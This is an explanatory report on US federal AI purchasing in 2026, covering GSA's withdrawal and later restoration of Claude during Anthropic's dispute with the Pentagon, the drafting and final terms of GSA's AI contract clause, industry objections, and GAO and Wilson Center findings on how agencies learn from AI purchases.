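For part of 2026, agencies could not get Claude through GSA. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In late February the Pentagon threatened to blacklist the company, and it later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The administration tried to ban the company's products across the government, and GSA withdrew them from its purchasing agreements and from USAi.

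In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

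GSA had restored Claude well before the appeals ruling. Its April budget request listed Anthropic among the companies on USAi, and in August FedScoop listed Claude among the OneGov offers about to expire. The October agreement came a month after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. The Department of Health and Human Services had also given the company a contract without competition, which Wilkinson took as a sign that its relations with civilian agencies were solid. Anthropic reported that weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, but did not give the starting number.

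The withdrawal is the clearest test so far of the plan's aim of letting any agency choose among several models. The dispute was about military use and surveillance, but civilian agencies also lost access to Claude. They still had a choice of models, since they could buy ChatGPT or Gemini for almost nothing. But any office that had built its work around Claude had to change tools for reasons unrelated to its own needs. Central purchasing made this easier, because GSA negotiates for all agencies and can also withdraw a product from all of them.

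GSA's price list now shows Claude as available to all federal agencies, although the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic remains in force. The new discount runs until January 2029, but it would not protect agencies if Claude were withdrawn again. An agency that relies on Claude would be prudent to keep another model ready.

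## Contract terms for AI and the sharing of lessons between agencies

A OneGov agreement fixes the price of a model, but an agency also needs terms on what the vendor may do with the agency's data, how the model should behave and where it comes from. GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause on these points, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. The part on neutrality comes from the Action Plan's recommendation that the government sign contracts only with developers whose models are free of ideological bias.

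### From the order on bias to GSA's first draft

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on the day the plan was released, making neutrality a condition for the language models that agencies buy. OMB issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. Agencies then had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate their own models and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

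GSA released its first draft of the clause on 6 March, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that this was soon after the government's break with Anthropic. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. Under those terms, a company could not have imposed the limits Anthropic wanted.

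The data rules barred a vendor from using government data to train or improve any model, to target advertising or to inform its business decisions. Its staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary, and the government had to be able to see a log of each access. When the contract ended, the vendor had to delete the data and certify in writing that it had done so. Agencies would be able to export everything, including past conversations, in open formats so that they would not become dependent on one vendor.

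Within 30 days of an award, the contractor had to disclose every AI system it used for the work and whether anyone had modified those systems to comply with foreign rules. Each system had to summarise the steps between a question and its answer. GSA also reserved the right to test models with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to show the vendor.

GSA accepted comments until 3 April and published a revised draft on 17 June. The new version would apply only where a language model processes government data, with an exception for AI embedded in common commercial products, according to PilieroMazza (2026). GSA also dropped its ban on foreign AI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains that contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of models from American companies free of foreign control.

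### The objections of Palantir, Nvidia and others

Companies and other groups sent GSA more than 75 comments on the June draft. Much of the debate was over who should be responsible when one company supplies a model and another sells it to an agency. Palantir, whose software platform can run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

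Nvidia objected on behalf of developers because it was worried about open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anybody can download and run them. The June draft passed duties down to these developers, who might never handle government data or deal with the government. Nvidia argued that they could not meet those duties, so their models would drop out of federal contracting. Microsoft was also concerned about third-party and open models, and PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

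Nvidia supported its comment with a July letter signed by more than 230 companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. The companies wrote that open models help users avoid lock-in to a single provider. Lock-in is also the main worry about OneGov's introductory prices.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) complained that the clause departed from common commercial practice and conflicted with the administration's aim of promoting commercial AI. Its members could not guarantee that someone else's model was neutral. Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Some companies warned that they might look for federal work outside GSA's contracts. If enough did, the clause would undermine the uniform buying it was supposed to support.

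### What the clause requires now

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its acquisition rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from 19 October. They can also add it to existing contracts. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through rulemaking, with another round of public comment.

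| Term | First draft, March 2026 | Revised draft, June 2026 | Clause in force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Origin of models | American AI only | "Maximize" models from US companies free of foreign control | Conditions on origin and foreign control remain, with relief for fully open models |
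| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, AI agents and document tools with built-in language models among the products the clause covers. A contractor's internal use of AI is generally exempt if the government has no access to the tool and no government data goes into it. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service.

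GSA kept strong protections for data. Companies that provide hosting, maintenance or technical support may access government data only as far as the contract requires. The final version also protects "government usage context", records of an agency's AI use that would reveal how the government works. For example, a log of prompts might show which company an agency was investigating, even if no single prompt did. M-25-22's limits on training commercial AI with agency data still apply.

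Vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model more biased, less truthful or less safe, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. They must also provide documentation on request.

The final clause limits what a vendor can owe for decommissioning a model after a termination for cause to 25% of the affected order, or $250,000 on an order worth $1 million. But if GSA measures an order by its price, the limit on a 47-cent Gemini order would be about 12 cents, so the penalty would be negligible for the cheapest products.

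### The remaining worries about neutrality

GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles". Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, reacted with "Hallelujah" and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. GSA could not remove the requirement altogether because the executive order still binds agencies, and contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles if asked.

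The government also kept its right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the wording to pressure a vendor, though the shorter final version left less room for this than the drafts had.

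A vendor that wants to keep its contract may adjust a model to suit officials, even without a formal demand. This concern is reasonable because an agency can now suspend a model at any time and "ideological content" has no obvious test. But a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy is much easier to meet than a guarantee of neutrality.

The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the federal market.

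### Uniform terms and open models

The plan calls for purchasing to be as uniform as practicable. Officials working on benefits claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that their department's standard AI contract language was outdated and that government-wide wording would help. FEMA could not make its vendor keep testing the planning tool, but under the new terms it could at least have run tests itself.

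Uniformity depends on how many contracts contain the clause. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule in an update on 6 November 2026, which would cover most OneGov purchases. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the clause to apply across GSA's government-wide contracts. But agencies also buy AI through their own contracts, and they have had to write their own rules for M-26-04. The Department of Energy issued its rules in May in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). A vendor selling to Energy both directly and through GSA may therefore face two sets of terms for the same model.

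The plan also encourages open-weight models, and GSA has addressed Nvidia's main objection about them. The clause's duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer who publishes a model and never sees that data should have no duties under it.

GSA was stricter about foreign control. Contractors need not pass these conditions down for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the parameters. Few leading developers publish that much; Meta's Llama models, for example, are open-weight only and do not qualify. This limit on the exception should matter little for an American model, which can meet conditions on origin anyway, but it could keep out a Chinese one. That fits the plan reasonably well, since the White House wanted America to have the leading open models.

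### Whether agencies share capabilities and uses

It is unclear whether anyone set up the Advanced Technology Transfer and Capability Sharing Program. In April 2026 GAO described two government-wide initiatives to improve AI purchasing: CAISI's work on testing, and a GSA "community of practice" with monthly meetings on buying and using AI. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) credited GSA with USAi, OneGov and a resource called Buy AI. Neither source named the capability-sharing program. It may still exist, under this name or another, because GAO was studying purchasing and the Wilson Center discussed only some of the plan's recommendations individually. USAi gives agencies a capability that GSA built, but not a way to pass their own tools to one another.

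The plan called for agencies to be able to see one another's uses of AI. They can do this in OMB's AI Use Case Inventory, which predates the plan and is incomplete. Agency leaders told GAO about one recent use that was missing from the public inventory, and the Defense Department's list of more than 200 AI activities is classified. Neither GAO nor the Wilson Center describes a separate catalogue within GSA's toolbox.

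Buy AI, apparently the web page GSA now calls Buy SI, mainly helps agencies find products. It lists current OneGov offers and their prices, along with USAi. An agency choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini can compare discounts there, but it would also want to know how well each product had worked for other agencies.

That kind of information belongs in the repository that M-25-22 required GSA to develop by October 2025. GAO wants agencies to submit material to a "GSA-managed repository" but does not describe what it contains. Only executive branch agencies are supposed to have access, so outsiders cannot check how much useful contract language it holds.

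### What GAO found about lessons from past purchases

GAO had better evidence on whether agencies were ready to contribute lessons. None of the four agencies it examined systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, and officials said their policies did not require it. GAO's auditors examined 13 AI acquisitions: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), three at VA and two at GSA, one of which was USAi. They reviewed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible.

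VA tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, but retired it in January 2023 after deciding that the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Staff did not write down what they learned, although VA had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.

FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings. They also expected it to make mistakes in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for 12 months. DHS reported in February 2026 that FEMA no longer used the model.

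Other teams had learned lessons that would have been useful elsewhere. The Army rejected a proposal to charge about $300,000 per vehicle each year for targeting software, which would have cost more than $500 million a year in licences alone. Staff on Maven, a Defense Department system that finds potential targets in imagery, learned that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables without clear contract requirements, and they added performance measures to later contracts. The USAi team reused terms that had worked in GSA's earlier AI purchases, so lessons do get shared when the right people happen to know about them.

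GAO cautions that its 13 cases do not represent all federal AI buying. The finding about policies is better supported, because the auditors read the four agencies' AI policies as well as interviewing staff. However, it is slightly dated, because the policies were those in force in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them.

GAO recommended that each agency require officials to collect lessons systematically, including good contract clauses, and submit them to GSA's repository. All four agencies agreed, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. In mid-July, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, which means it had not yet confirmed that any agency had done enough. GSA had not required its own buyers to contribute, even though it manages the repository.

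A new policy will not be enough if sharing lessons just means filling in another form. Contracting officers have little reason to describe a failed purchase unless they are given time to do it and other buyers use what they write. GSA could start by asking agencies what they would do differently on its own OneGov orders, where it already knows the products and prices.

### The Wilson Center's audit of the plan

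The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked progress on all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented, nine as in progress and 33 as "not publicly verifiable".

The Wilson Center gave credit only for work with public evidence, so some of the 33 recommendations may be further along than they appear, and a repository open only to agencies would be hard to credit. Its test for completion is lenient, because a recommendation counts as completed once the administration has produced a public "administrative output", such as guidance or a new program, whether or not that output has achieved anything. The Wilson Center acknowledges that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

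The Wilson Center called GSA's purchasing tools one of the clearest outputs of the plan's innovation pillar. But it found only limited evidence that they had improved the quality of purchases across government, and noted that small startups still struggle with long contracting cycles.

The Wilson Center relied on GAO's study for its doubts about quality. But every contract in GAO's sample dates from before the plan, and nearly all the OneGov orders came after the auditors had chosen their cases. The study shows that agencies were poorly prepared to learn from their purchases, but it does not show whether the new tools have helped them buy better. To find out, GAO would have to examine orders placed since August 2025.
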